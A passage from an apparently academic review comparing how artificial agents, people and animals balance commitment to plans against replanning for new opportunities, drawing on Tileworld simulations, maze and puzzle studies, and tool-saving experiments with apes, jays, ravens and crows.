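ME behaves differently from all three when a better opportunity comes up. Suppose a stall at the halfway point offers a feast worth 12, which would leave the agent too full for the canteen. The canteen is still open and the trip is still worth 9. ME would compare 12 with 9 and eat the feast. An agent with blind or single-minded commitment to the canteen meal would walk on. An open-minded agent would too, unless it first dropped the canteen meal as a goal, and the definition of open-minded commitment does not specify when it should do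 that.

Rao and Georgeff rule out endless postponement with an axiom that the agent eventually gives up every intention. A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so they can prove that it will eventually believe this. If the canteen had closed for good, the agent would eventually have to believe, wrongly, that it had eaten. To prove that the agent really succeeds, they have to assume that its beliefs are true, and they acknowledge that real agents often can't meet this condition. Definitions like these make the kinds of commitment precise, but finding out which kind earns more reward requires comparing them in a simulated world.

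### Tileworld

In 1990, the computer scientists Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced such a world, called Tileworld. (Pollack is not the philosopher John Pollock, who argued for judging whole plans.) An agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles, and earns points by filling holes with tiles. Holes appear and disappear as the agent moves, at a rate the experimenter sets. Tileworld is a better test of opportunism than the juice example because the agent could not have foreseen a new hole when it made its plan, whereas ME knew about the juice from the start.

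Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that often reconsider their plans with agents that rarely do. They found that commitment can be an effective strategy. An agent's performance also depended on how fast the world changed, how much the agent knew about it, and how reliably the agent's actions worked.

Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the comparison in a richer version of the simulated world. The agent had to keep itself fueled, could stockpile tiles as well as fill holes, and earned more for tiles whose shape matched the hole. It could carry several tiles at once, but this used fuel faster. She had added these features partly because the original world gave an agent very little to deliberate about.

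Pollack's agents used a filter to limit which new options they thought about. The filter screened out options that conflicted with an agent's existing goals, unless an option looked important enough at first sight to trigger an override. Pollack tested 14 strengths of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 trials for each combination, or 7,854 trials in total. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before it had finished its current plan. The least committed agent interrupted its actions to consider every change it perceived.

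The most committed agent scored modestly higher on average than the least committed one at every speed. The difference was statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest speeds, and the evidence for it was strongest at a speed of 20 on a scale from 1 to 60. Beyond a certain point in either direction, further changes in commitment did not affect the score.

Pollack explains the pattern by two losses that grow with the speed of the world. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them all, so a filter saves little. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by spending time thinking, so the filter helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so every good option that the filter discards matters more. At the fastest speed, both agents filled so few holes that there was little to compare.

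In this experiment, thinking took time, which gave the committed agent an advantage. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, varied planning time directly, setting it to 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. Their agent moved on a 20-by-20 grid and only had to reach a hole to earn 10 points. A "bold" agent never replanned until it had carried out its whole plan, and a "cautious" agent replanned before every action, as ME did. They measured effectiveness, the agent's score divided by the highest score it could in principle have achieved, and ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting.

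When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, and the cautious agent overtook it when the world's speed reached about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. When planning took four steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most, because it replanned after every move.

The bold agent's advantage when planning takes no time is surprising. Schut and Wooldridge explain it with the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan when the world is unlikely to change much. This explains why replanning would be unnecessary in a slow world, but not why it would do harm when it takes no time, since the cautious agent should choose the same hole again if nothing has changed.

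A possible cause is that both agents always go for the nearest hole. Suppose an agent is 5 moves from one hole when another appears 4 moves away in the opposite direction, and the first hole will disappear in 8 moves. The bold agent fills the first hole after 5 moves and, if the second lasts long enough, fills that one after 14. The cautious agent turns round and fills the second hole after 4 moves. It is then 9 moves from the first hole, which disappears before the agent arrives.

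Free replanning cannot lower the expected total reward of an agent that has consistent preferences and judges its options correctly, because the agent can always keep its old plan. Replanning can harm an agent that uses a short-sighted rule, such as the one that takes one more snack before every job, because each new decision is another chance to make the same mistake.

### Deciding whether to think

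Schut and Wooldridge's main aim was to let an agent choose its own level of commitment. They based their method on work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat thinking as one more action that the agent can take. By default, the agent carries out the next step of its plan. It stops to think only if

expected value of the action chosen after thinking − value of the next planned action − cost of the time

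is greater than zero.

The agent could apply this halfway to the canteen. Suppose a drink is there with probability q, and the agent can only find out by stopping to look and plan again. Replanning adds 2 to the total if the drink is there and nothing otherwise, so it is worthwhile when 2q exceeds the cost. At a cost of 0.5, the drink only has to be there one day in four. The agent that replanned before every action needed it to be there two days in three, because it also incurred the cost of planning at places where there was nothing to find.

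Working out the expected value of thinking is a kind of thinking too, and it can take longer than the planning it is meant to save. Schut and Wooldridge keep it manageable by considering only one kind of thought, the reconsideration of intentions. In Tileworld, their adaptive agent makes a single comparison before each move. It reconsiders when

D ≥ A / N,

where D is the distance to the hole it is heading for, A is the average distance from the agent to all the squares on the grid, and N is the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last reconsidered. The right-hand side is a rough guess at the distance to the nearest new hole.

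If the average distance to a hole is 8 moves and about two new holes have appeared, the agent estimates that the nearest new one is 4 moves away. It stops to reconsider if its current hole is 6 moves away, but continues if that hole is 3 moves away. The agent becomes less likely to reconsider as it approaches its goal, because a new hole is less likely to be closer.

Schut and Wooldridge tell the adaptive agent how fast the world changes but not when or where holes appear. The agent estimates how many chances it has probably missed and checks for new holes when the estimate is high enough, rather than responding to a particular new hole. By contrast, the third agent in the canteen example sees the drink first and then plans.

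When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than both the bold and the cautious agent at every speed. As planning took longer, its lead over the bold agent shrank, and when making a plan took four steps, the two were about equally effective. However, the adaptive agent made far fewer moves. This would be a clear advantage in a world like ME's, where a tired agent loses points by walking, although some of the difference may be due to the time the adaptive agent spent planning instead of moving.

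Schut and Wooldridge also report that the adaptive agent became less committed as planning took longer. They measure commitment as (k − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions in the plan and k is the number the agent carries out before replanning. Replanning after the third action of a six-action plan gives a commitment of 0.4. They attribute the decline to the fact that more can change while the agent is planning, which makes it attractive to replan sooner.

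Bratman's argument suggests the opposite, that an agent should reconsider less often when thinking takes a lot of time. The general rule accounts for this by subtracting a penalty for time, but the Tileworld comparison leaves that penalty out. There, a longer planning time can only raise N, which makes the agent reconsider sooner. The decline in commitment therefore follows from the simplified rule and is not evidence that less commitment is best when planning is slow. The adaptive agent might have kept more of its lead if the comparison had included the penalty.

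The rule also underestimates the distance to the nearest hole. With four new holes, it puts the nearest at a quarter of the average distance, but on a two-dimensional grid the nearest would typically be more than half the average distance away. The agent therefore looks up more often than it would with an exact calculation. It still beat both fixed policies when planning was free, so a crude rule can be useful if it takes the right factors into account.

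Van Zee and Icard also treat reconsideration as reasoning about reasoning, but they look for different rules. They model Tileworld as a Markov decision process and have developed several strategies an agent can use to decide whether to think.

### What a new option adds to existing plans

An agent that stops to think has to work out what the new option is worth. This is easy in Schut and Wooldridge's Tileworld, because every hole brings 10 points and the agent pursues one at a time. An agent with several plans also has to consider how the option would interact with them, because it can be worth more or less combined with those plans than alone.

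Suppose a shop next to the canteen sells something worth 1.5 to the agent. A special trip there would take two walks at a cost of 1 each, so the purchase alone is worth −0.5. If the agent is already going to the canteen, the shop requires no extra walking and the purchase is worth the full 1.5. Now suppose that the drink at the halfway point spoils the agent's appetite and reduces the value of the meal from 10 to 7. The drink is worth 2 alone, but −1 to an agent with a plan to eat. The agent should accept an option when

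benefit of the option > cost of all its plans with the option − cost of its plans without it,

where the cost includes any loss of value in the existing plans. This is the same comparison that Pollock recommends for changes to a master plan.

Plans are usually incomplete, so the agent may not know how much extra effort an option will take. Suppose it has decided to go to the canteen but doesn't yet know which of two roads will be open. If the shop is on one of them, visiting it takes no extra walks when that road is open and two when it isn't. The agent can accept an option worth 3 immediately, because it is worthwhile either way. For an option worth 1.5, it has to find out more or wait. Even a vague plan therefore saves thinking, because a rough range for the extra effort is often enough to decide.

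A filter of Pollack's kind allows this sort of opportunism. It discards only options that conflict with existing goals, so the agent could still consider the shop. The feast conflicts with the canteen meal, so the agent would consider it only if it triggered the override. But if the override requires a full comparison between the feast and the meal, the agent has to do all the thinking that the filter was supposed to prevent.

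In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani uses Bratman's framework to look for principles for when an agent ought to undo a commitment. One option is for the agent to monitor the individual considerations behind its preference without recalculating the preference. For example, an agent on its way to the canteen might have chosen it for its price and distance. If it sees a sign advertising a cheaper meal nearby, it has a reason to reconsider. If the weather changes in a way that affects neither price nor distance, the agent can ignore the change without working out what it would do in the rain.

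Hayes-Roth (1993), in *Opportunistic control of action in intelligent agents*, separates an agent's commitment to actions it has prepared in advance from its sensitivity to events while it acts. The comparison of bold and cautious agents combines the two. She argues that agents rarely need the extremes, such as carrying out a plan without looking at the world. The best balance depends on how predictable the situation is and how tightly the agent's goals constrain it. An agent can therefore keep to its plan almost all the time and still react quickly to a few events that matter.

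### Planners that watch for particular chances

Borrajo and Veloso (2021), in *Computing Opportunities to Augment Plans for Novel Replanning during Execution*, built a planner that combines commitment to a plan with sensitivity to new opportunities. They point out that programs that monitor a plan usually look for failures by checking whether the conditions for the remaining actions still hold. This check doesn't detect changes that make a better plan possible. Modern planners also delete actions that are impossible at the start, so their plans don't account for those actions becoming possible later.

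In their example, a robot has to collect several documents. It carries them in a locked briefcase but doesn't have the key. Copies are available in different rooms, so the robot plans to go from room to room. Picking up a document costs 1 and moving to another room costs 10. If there are three documents in three rooms and the robot starts in the first, the plan costs 3 + 20 = 23. If the robot finds the key after picking up the first copy, it can take the other two documents out of the briefcase at a cost of 2, which brings the total to 3.

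The planner prepares for this before the robot sets out. It works backwards through the finished plan and looks at each condition the plan has to achieve, such as holding the third document. For each one, it searches for other actions that would achieve it but that the robot can't carry out. It then lists the missing facts that rule those actions out, leaving out any that the robot could make true through its own actions. In the example, the only fact listed is that the robot has the key.

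The planner lists these facts with the steps of the plan where they would help and with all earlier steps. After each action, the robot checks only the listed facts. If one has become true, the planner makes a new plan and adopts it only if it is more efficient than the rest of the old one. The list acts like the override on a filter, but the planner derives it from the plan, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which events are important.

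Borrajo and Veloso tested the method on problems with 5 to 40 documents and rooms. They made the key appear after a fixed number of steps, or after 10%, 50% or 90% of the original plan. They compared the method with a planner that replanned whenever anything in the world changed.

Both planners had nearly the same execution costs. A key that appeared early reduced the cost by 80 to 90%, and one that appeared halfway through reduced it by about half. But relative to the time needed for the first plan, the selective planner's total computing time was about a tenth of the other planner's, including the time it took to work out the list.

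The test conditions favoured selective monitoring. The robot saw a new object every time it acted, so the other planner had to replan at every step, almost always without benefit. The experiments also used only one kind of world, in which a single fact made a very large difference. They show that an agent can keep most of the benefit of constant replanning with much less computation when it can list the relevant facts in advance. In a world where many small changes matter, the list would be longer and the reduction in computation presumably smaller.

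This planner would also miss some of the opportunities that ME takes, because it looks only for easier ways to achieve goals it already has. On the way to the canteen, it could respond to a stall halfway there that sells the same meal, but it would ignore the drink and the ten-dollar bill because neither helps it eat. In this respect it resembles a single-minded agent that replans.

Other planners treat additional rewards as optional goals. Borrajo and Veloso mention work by Michael Cashmore and colleagues on autonomous underwater vehicles, in which the designer defines extra goals that the vehicle can pursue if it has resources to spare. A vehicle that can't predict how long an inspection will take has to reserve some time and battery power. If the inspection goes quickly, it can use part of that reserve for another task. Such a planner could take the drink if someone had listed drinks among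 the optional goals. ME didn't need such a list, but it had to search again after every action.

### Charging ME for its planning

In Tileworld terms, ME was a cautious agent whose planning took no time, since its world did not change while it planned. A penalty for planning would change Liu and Schubert's comparison between the full agent and the single-minded one only slightly, because both replanned after every action. If the penalty were the same for each round of planning, it would not change the full agent's lead per action in the 2015 runs.

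The penalty for planning would matter in comparing ME with a committed version that carries out all three actions of each plan before searching again, because the committed version would plan only a third as often. It would also miss some chances and need some way to stop when a fire blocked the road. The Tileworld results suggest that it could do quite well in a slowly changing world, perhaps even with no penalty for planning. ME's walk back to the gym and then to the school again looks like the kind of reversal that commitment can prevent, although ME may have planned both walks from the start.

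Some of the findings from Tileworld should hold in many other worlds. Reconsidering is worth more when useful changes are frequent and less when thinking takes more time, as both the experiments and the sums in the canteen example show. But the speed of change at which a cautious agent overtakes a bold one presumably depends on the size of the grid and how long holes last. If Schut and Wooldridge's measure of speed gives the number of time units that pass in the world for each of the agent's moves, then a hole lasts about 9 to 34 moves at the crossing point of 28. The farthest square on the grid is 19 moves away, so the bold agent starts to fall behind at roughly the speed at which a hole may disappear before the agent can reach it.

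Tileworld opportunities are also unusually simple. An agent that turns away from one hole for another loses only the moves it has made. On ME's pasta trip, the agent loses little by stopping for something else on the way home, because it keeps the ingredients. Someone who leaves a meal half cooked may lose everything. How much an agent loses when interrupted depends on what it has already achieved and how long that lasts, which a grid of identical holes cannot represent. Pollack's version had more varied tasks and commitment still did better, which is some evidence that the result does not depend on the simplest form of the game.

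A physical robot must also judge from imperfect sensors whether its plan is still working. In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues combined a BDI agent with a robot navigation system based on fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth. They illustrate this with a robot that regularly fetches items in a food factory. The example shows how the parts can fit together, but finding out how often such a robot should reconsider its plan would take repeated trials like those in Tileworld.

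These simulations also make it harder to interpret an agent that walks past the drink. It may not value drinks, or it may value them but have judged that replanning wasn't worth the time. An experimenter can test this by reducing the time lost to planning, for instance by pausing the world at the halfway point. An agent that was saving time should then replan and take the drink. An agent that doesn't value drinks will walk past however long the pause, and so will one that always keeps to its first plan. To distinguish between those two, the experimenter can put the drink where the agent can see it from home.

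## Experiments with people and animals: foresight or learned habit

Experimenters can control how far ahead a reward lies, although they cannot set a person's planning horizon as they can an agent's. If a step is useful only when enough moves remain to reach the reward, foresight and habit lead to different choices.

### Accepting a loss to reach a gain

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, used a maze of six boxes on a computer screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes. Each move won or lost a fixed amount: +140, +20 or −20 pence, or a large loss. The 46 volunteers practised the layout until they could reach a given box in nine trials out of ten. In each round of the main task, they started in a random box with two to eight moves to make and tried to get the highest total.

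One move lost 20 but made a later win of 140 possible. Players with at least two moves left chose it about 90% of the time. On the last move, it lost 20 with no chance of the later win, while the other key won 20, yet players still chose it about 40% of the time.

A habit that ignored the number of moves left would have produced the same rate in both situations, so the drop from 90% to 40% is good evidence that players took the later win into account. But 40% is too high to be explained by simple planning errors. Huys and colleagues attribute it to a learned attraction to the box, which had often led to a win. That attraction would also account for part of the 90%.

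Players were more reluctant to accept the large loss, which was 70 for 15 of them, 100 for 16 and 140 for the other 15. In one three-move problem, the best route without the large loss ended at −20. Another route, which included both the large loss and the win of 140, also ended at −20 if the loss was 140, but at +50 if the loss was 70. Players who faced the loss of 70 could find this better route. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and so miss the win that followed it.

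Huys and colleagues attribute this to pruning, which means that a person stops thinking about a sequence of moves on reaching a large loss. In their model,

value of a move = its reward + (1 − p) × value of the best continuation,

where p is the probability that the player stops looking ahead at that point. The factor 1 − p does the same work as a discount factor, except that p can be higher after a large loss than after other moves. It was higher for 40 of the 46 players.

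Suppose a loss of 70 leads to a win of 140. A player who stops looking ahead after half of all large losses values the pair at −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0 and has no reason to accept it. Ordinary dislike of losses would lower the value less, to −98 + 140 = 42, because the players weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains. Pruning improved the model's fit even after Huys and colleagues allowed for this dislike. A model with complete lookahead predicted 77% of the players' choices, while one with pruning and learned attraction predicted 91%.

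Pruning was harmless when the large loss was 140, because there was always an equally good route that avoided it. When the loss was 70 or 100, pruning reduced players' winnings, but they pruned just as much. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex and not a strategy that people adapt to the task. That may be too strong, since each player had only 48 rounds, of which the analysis used the last 24. The players may not have had time to learn that pruning was losing them money.

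### How far ahead people look

People do seem to adapt how far ahead they look in other tasks. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave people 90 puzzles on their phones. Players had a minute per puzzle to draw a path through all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always heading for the nearest gem solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others. A puzzle had a depth of five, for instance, if a planner could solve it by finding the shortest path through the next five gems, but not through fewer.

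Eluchans and colleagues compared players' first attempts, up to the point where they turned back, with eight planners that looked one to eight gems ahead. For each group of puzzles, the planner that looked just far enough ahead to solve them matched the players best. People looked one gem ahead when that was enough and further when it wasn't.

These depths are probably higher than those of people in general, because the analysis included only the 65 of 160 participants who tried at least 80 of the puzzles. Players could also see the whole grid, so someone who recognised the shape of a good path at a glance would have looked the same as someone who had considered every gem in turn.

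Estimates of how far ahead chess players look vary. Eluchans and colleagues cite classical studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average and 6.8 to 9.1 at most, and another study in which grandmasters averaged 13.8. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues reported that players of a four-in-a-row game looked further ahead as they became more expert, up to a limit. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* puts the number of unfinished positions in this game at about 1.2 × 10¹⁶, too many for anyone to search completely, even though the board has only 36 squares.

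Beginners may hardly search at all. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 238 people unfamiliar board games from a set of 121. Before playing, the participants estimated how likely each game was to end in a draw and how likely the first player was to win. One model looks a single move ahead and rates each move by how far it advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's. It explained 81% of the variation in the participants' average judgements, about as much as any model could given the noise in the data. A model of an expert, which looks about five moves ahead and evaluates positions in a more refined way, explained 65%.

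The one-move model looks further ahead than its name suggests. To judge a game, it simulates about six games against itself, usually to the end, choosing each move with one step of lookahead. It therefore follows a few possible futures a long way without searching the alternatives at each step, much as Laidlaw and colleagues' method judges an action by playing on at random. The model also broadly matched the moves that other people made in their first games, so a beginner who gives up an immediate advantage may have compared very few plans.

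### Noticing a chance and remembering a goal

These tasks test foresight, but they offer little scope for opportunism because the players know all the rewards from the start. Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth studied opportunism in 1979 by asking people to think aloud while planning a day of errands in an imaginary town. There were too many errands for one day, so people had to decide which to do and in what order.

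The planners could change the whole plan because of a small detail, rather than starting with an outline and filling it in. Someone might settle on an important errand, notice on the map that another shop was close by, add it, and then rearrange the rest of the day around that part of town.

The Hayes-Roths' model reproduces this with many small "specialists", each of which makes one kind of decision. They share a record called a blackboard. When the blackboard contains something a specialist can use, such as two errands on the same street, that specialist proposes an addition. Another part of the model selects which proposal to take up next. Decisions about details can therefore lead to decisions about the outline, and vice versa.

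This is opportunism in thought. The planners had the map in front of them, so they noticed what followed from facts they already had, whereas the drink on the road to the canteen was new information. Thinking aloud also reveals only the steps that people put into words.

Andrea Patalano and Colleen Seifert studied what happens when a person sets a goal aside and a chance to achieve it turns up later. In their experiments, people learned a set of goals and later saw objects that could help with them. Objects that people had already thought of using for a goal were better reminders of it than equally useful objects they had not considered.

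Patalano and Seifert use the term "predictive encoding" for cases where a person can't yet achieve a goal, works out what would help, and stores the goal in memory together with those things. For example, someone who wants to hang a picture and has decided that they need a nail will probably think of the picture when they see one, but they may walk past strong tape that would work just as well. Borrajo and Veloso's planner lists in advance the facts that would make a better plan possible, so it similarly detects the opportunities on its list and misses others.

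Failure to remember the goal is therefore another possible reason for missing an opportunity. A person may value the reward, have time to think and be willing to change plans, but still pass the object by because nothing about it reminds them of the goal.

### Apes, jays and ravens

Animals can't think aloud, so experimenters look for behavior that makes sense only as preparation for a later event. In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) tested bonobos and orangutans, five of each according to Scientific American. The apes first learned to use a tool to get a treat from an apparatus. In the test, the experimenters blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from suitable and unsuitable tools. The ape then had to carry its choice to a waiting room and bring it back an hour later.

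The apes returned with a suitable tool and got the treat about 30% of the time, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*. The success rate expected by chance is lower than the 25% an ape would get by picking one of four objects at random, because the ape also had to take the tool out of the room, keep it and bring it back, which it would seldom do by accident. Mulcahy and Call found that the apes did all this more often than a baseline predicted. After a 14-hour wait, an orangutan named Dokana brought back the right tool in 7 of 11 trials, and a bonobo named Kuno did better still. The apes also succeeded when they couldn't see the apparatus while choosing.

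Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) tested western scrub-jays, which store food in the wild. Each bird spent some mornings in a room where it got breakfast and others in a room where it got none. One evening, the experimenters gave the bird nuts and let it store them in either room. The jays stored about three times as many in the room without breakfast as in the other. During training they had received only powdered nuts, which they couldn't store, so they had never been rewarded for storing food in that room.

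The jays might still have stored more there just because they associated the room with hunger. In a second experiment, both rooms provided breakfast, but each always had its own kind of food. The jays tended to store in each room the food they did not expect to find there. An association with hunger can't explain this, but an inborn tendency to spread different foods around might. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) adds that Canada jays did not prefer to store food in the room without breakfast, and that some research on planning in animals has failed to replicate.

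Ravens also store food, but they don't normally use tools or trade. *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) therefore tested whether they could prepare for either. Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each condition. They learned to drop a stone into an apparatus to release food, or to exchange a bottle cap for food with a person. They also learned that certain other objects were useless. In the tests, each bird chose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones, usually long before it could use the object it picked. In two of the tests, the tray also held a small piece of food that the bird could eat at once.

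The table lists the tests in the order in which the birds took them.

| Delay before use | Food on the tray | Stone chosen | Bottle cap chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Random choices would have been right 25% of the time without the food and 20% with it. The birds did not always use what they had chosen. In the first test, they later exchanged about 78% of the bottle caps. As a control, Kabadayi and Osvath offered trays that held the small piece of food but no stone or bottle cap, and the ravens always took the food. So when they chose the stone or the cap instead, they were giving up food they wanted.

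### Whether the tool is simply attractive

The ravens had practised getting food with the stone and the bottle cap before the tests. An object that has often led to food can become attractive in itself, just as a clicker becomes rewarding to an animal that hears it before every treat. A raven could then pick up the stone because it likes the stone, without anticipating the apparatus.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this idea with a model of learning. The model stores a value w for each thing the animal can perceive and a value v for each action it can take there. Suppose the animal perceives S, does B and then perceives S′. It updates both values:

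change in w(S) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

change in v(S, B) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B)]

Here u is the inborn value of what the animal perceives next, such as food, and α is the learning rate. The animal usually takes the action with the highest v and never works out a sequence of future events.

In the simulations, the good food was worth 6, the small piece of food 2, and α was 0.2. In each practice trial, the animal first takes the tool and comes to the apparatus, then uses the tool to get the food. If the apparatus starts with a value of 0 and taking the tool starts with a value of 1, and we ignore the small cost that Lind gives each action, the values change as follows.

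| Practice trials | Value of the apparatus | Value of taking the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 35 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The value of taking the tool dips at first because the apparatus has no value yet, then rises as the apparatus gains value. After eight trials, about the minimum the ravens had with the stone, taking the tool is worth more than the small piece of food. After 35 trials, the number they had with the bottle cap, it is worth almost as much as the good food.

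Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the ape and raven experiments with the same settings. They chose the useful objects far more often than chance and, like the real animals, did better in the raven experiment than in the ape experiment. Lind attributes this difference to the ravens' longer training and their experience with the useless objects. Without the values w, the simulated animals never learned to take the tool and increasingly chose the small piece of food. The explanation therefore depends on value passing back from the food to the apparatus and then to the tool. The same process lets an agent with stored values act far-sightedly without a search.

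Some researchers who ran such tests had already recognised the problem. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) acknowledges that the apes in its study may have picked a token because it had a long history of reward, and only later remembered that they could exchange it.

Kabadayi and Osvath had two main arguments against habit. The first concerns each bird's first trial in each condition. The ravens chose the right object in all eight of these trials. Five of them, one for each bird, came before the bird had experienced the delay in either condition. Random choices would be right in all five about once in 1,000 attempts. Learning during the test can't explain those five choices. But the birds had learned before the test which objects were useful, and Lind's model also predicts that they would prefer those objects from the start.

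They also argue that the ravens did not have a fixed attraction to the useful object, because delay affected their choices. The ravens chose it every time when they could use it immediately, but only about 73% of the time when they had to wait 15 minutes and could have food now. Lind's simulations reproduced this difference, because without a delay each correct choice quickly led to a reward. The test without a delay also came last, after the birds had earned many more rewards with both objects. Running the two tests in a different order for different birds would have separated the effect of delay from that of practice.

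Lind's model fits other results less well. In the simulated bottle-cap test, the chance of taking the small piece of food instead of the cap was close to zero, but the real ravens took the food in 15 of 56 trials. A bird might do this because it weighs food now against better food later, or because it is impulsive.

The model also did not easily explain a test in which apes new to the study got a reward just for returning with the right tool, without using it. They returned with it in only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call argued that if conditioning explained the earlier results, the apes should have learned to carry the tool here too. Lind replies that the apes had less chance to connect the tool with the reward, because a long time passed between picking it up and getting the treat. With so few animals and trials, the result is weak evidence for either side.

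Lind concludes only that learning of this kind cannot be ruled out. He accepts that his model cannot yet explain experiments with species that store food, such as the jays, because it does not represent hunger and other changing needs.

### Changing the outcome, the task or the goal

The oldest way to distinguish foresight from habit is to change the value of the reward after training. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before one test they could drink their fill of that flavour, and before another they got a different flavour. In each test, the experimenters counted lever presses while the lever delivered no drink.

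Mice with limited training pressed the lever less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking a different one. They had drunk similar amounts on both days, so fullness alone doesn't explain the difference. The mice must have connected the lever with that particular drink. Researchers must withhold the drink during the test, or a mouse could learn by pressing that it no longer wanted the drink. After long training, animals may keep pressing even when they no longer want the reward, which researchers take as a sign of habit.

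The raven experiment would need a more lasting change, because a bird that has just eaten its fill will be hungry again when it can use the stone 17 hours later, and so should still take it. The experimenters could, for example, replace the food in the apparatus with something the bird dislikes and let the bird see this before it chooses. A bird with foresight should then leave the stone, while one that has simply learned to like stones should take it.

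Experimenters can also make several tools equally familiar and change the task. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, taught crows to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with a different apparatus. The birds also learned that they would see an apparatus with food in it, choose an object in another compartment five minutes later, and get access to the apparatus ten minutes after that.

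The crows learned this order with the stick. In the test, they saw either the apparatus that needed the stone or the one that needed the hook. A crow that chose the object with the best record in this procedure would have taken the stick every time. One crow chose correctly in 9 of 10 trials, two in 7, and the fourth in 3. Random choices among the five objects would have been right in 2 of 10.

This is stronger evidence than the raven experiment, because the attraction of any one tool can't explain why the crows switched between tools. Lind's model would not predict this switching unless it included a memory of the apparatus the crow had last seen. With such a memory, an association between apparatus and tool might be enough to explain the result, and Boeckle and colleagues accept that they can't completely rule out associative learning. They suggest destroying or removing the apparatus in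 front of the crow before it chooses. If the crow still took the tool, it would not be planning to use it. The sample is also small, since only four of the nine crows that began training reached the test.

Both kinds of test provide only a few informative trials per animal. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (Pereira, Godinho and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that provides many more. Mice moved around a maze of 36 towers joined by walkways. In each trial, a light came on at a randomly chosen tower, and the mouse got water if it went there. The next trial started from wherever the mouse was. With 36 towers there are 1,260 pairs of start and goal, too many for a mouse to learn a separate habit for each within a session or two.

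The shortest path often began by leading the mouse away from the light. Pereira and colleagues looked at the places where the shortest path and the direct line to the light went in different directions. One group of mice learned four mazes, and in the last two they chose the shortest path more often than chance on the first day. Across all the mazes, the experimenters recorded 59,651 journeys with 282,855 choices.

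These results make fixed routes an unlikely explanation and show that the mice learned the layout quickly. They don't show that a mouse worked through the path in its head before setting off. It might have learned roughly how far each junction was from each part of the maze, then moved to whichever neighbouring tower was closest to the goal. That would take one step of lookahead and accurate stored distances.

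Some animals take such steps without any training. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) describes chicks that got round a barrier by moving away from the object they wanted. They had no earlier experience of the problem, so past rewards can't have made that step attractive. The chicks may have foreseen the way round, or evolution may have given them a tendency to try it, which would serve the same purpose as a designer's bonus.

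### Why an unpleasant first step can appeal

A person who knows that a step will lead to a reward still has to bring themselves to take it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about motivation in the brain, thinks people do this by choosing between thoughts. The brain produces a thought, such as a memory or a plan, and estimates how good it is. If the thought seems good, it persists and can start to control what the person does, but if it seems bad, another thought replaces it.

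In Byrnes's example, after someone has enjoyed a cake, any thought that involves eating it again becomes more appealing. An idle wish for the cake is slightly appealing, a workable plan to get it is more so, and a decision to carry out the plan is even more so. This draws the person from wishing to planning and then to acting. The thought "I'm ordering the cake" is appealing even though phoning the bakery may be no fun in itself.

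The account also covers steps that feel bad. Suppose the person needs to order the cake today for next week, but they are ill and the idea of food disgusts them, which makes the thought of ordering unappealing. They may order anyway, because the plan as a whole still appeals to them or because they like to think of themselves as someone who plans sensibly.

This resembles reward shaping, in which each step towards a goal carries some of the goal's value. It differs from Lind's model, in which a tool gains value only if the raven has already come across it on the way to food. A person can think of a step they have never taken and find it appealing because of where it leads.

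One difficulty is that vividly daydreaming about eating cake seems to involve cake far more than searching a map for a cash machine does, yet the search is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replies that the brain must have some signal that distinguishes workable plans from fantasies, and that people learn early in life that workable plans lead to better results. Daydreams keep some appeal because they sometimes turn into plans. He does not specify the signal and says he has no rigorous model of this step. Without one, the account explains why a good plan would be motivating but not how the brain recognises a good plan.

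Another objection is that most such plans do not come from foresight. On this view, people order cakes a week ahead because they have seen others do it, just as many school-leavers look at universities because the people around them do. They could hardly learn to order ahead by trial and error, because the cake arrives a week after the call. Behaviour that serves long-term goals would be common because people copy those who succeed, and each person would need to work out very little.

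Many plans surely come from copying others, but people can copy either a fact or a custom. One person may learn from others that bakeries deliver what people order, then use that fact to get a cake, which is lookahead using a model learned from others. Another may learn only the custom of ordering. If both hear that the bakery has started using a recipe they hate, the first will cancel the order and the second won't.

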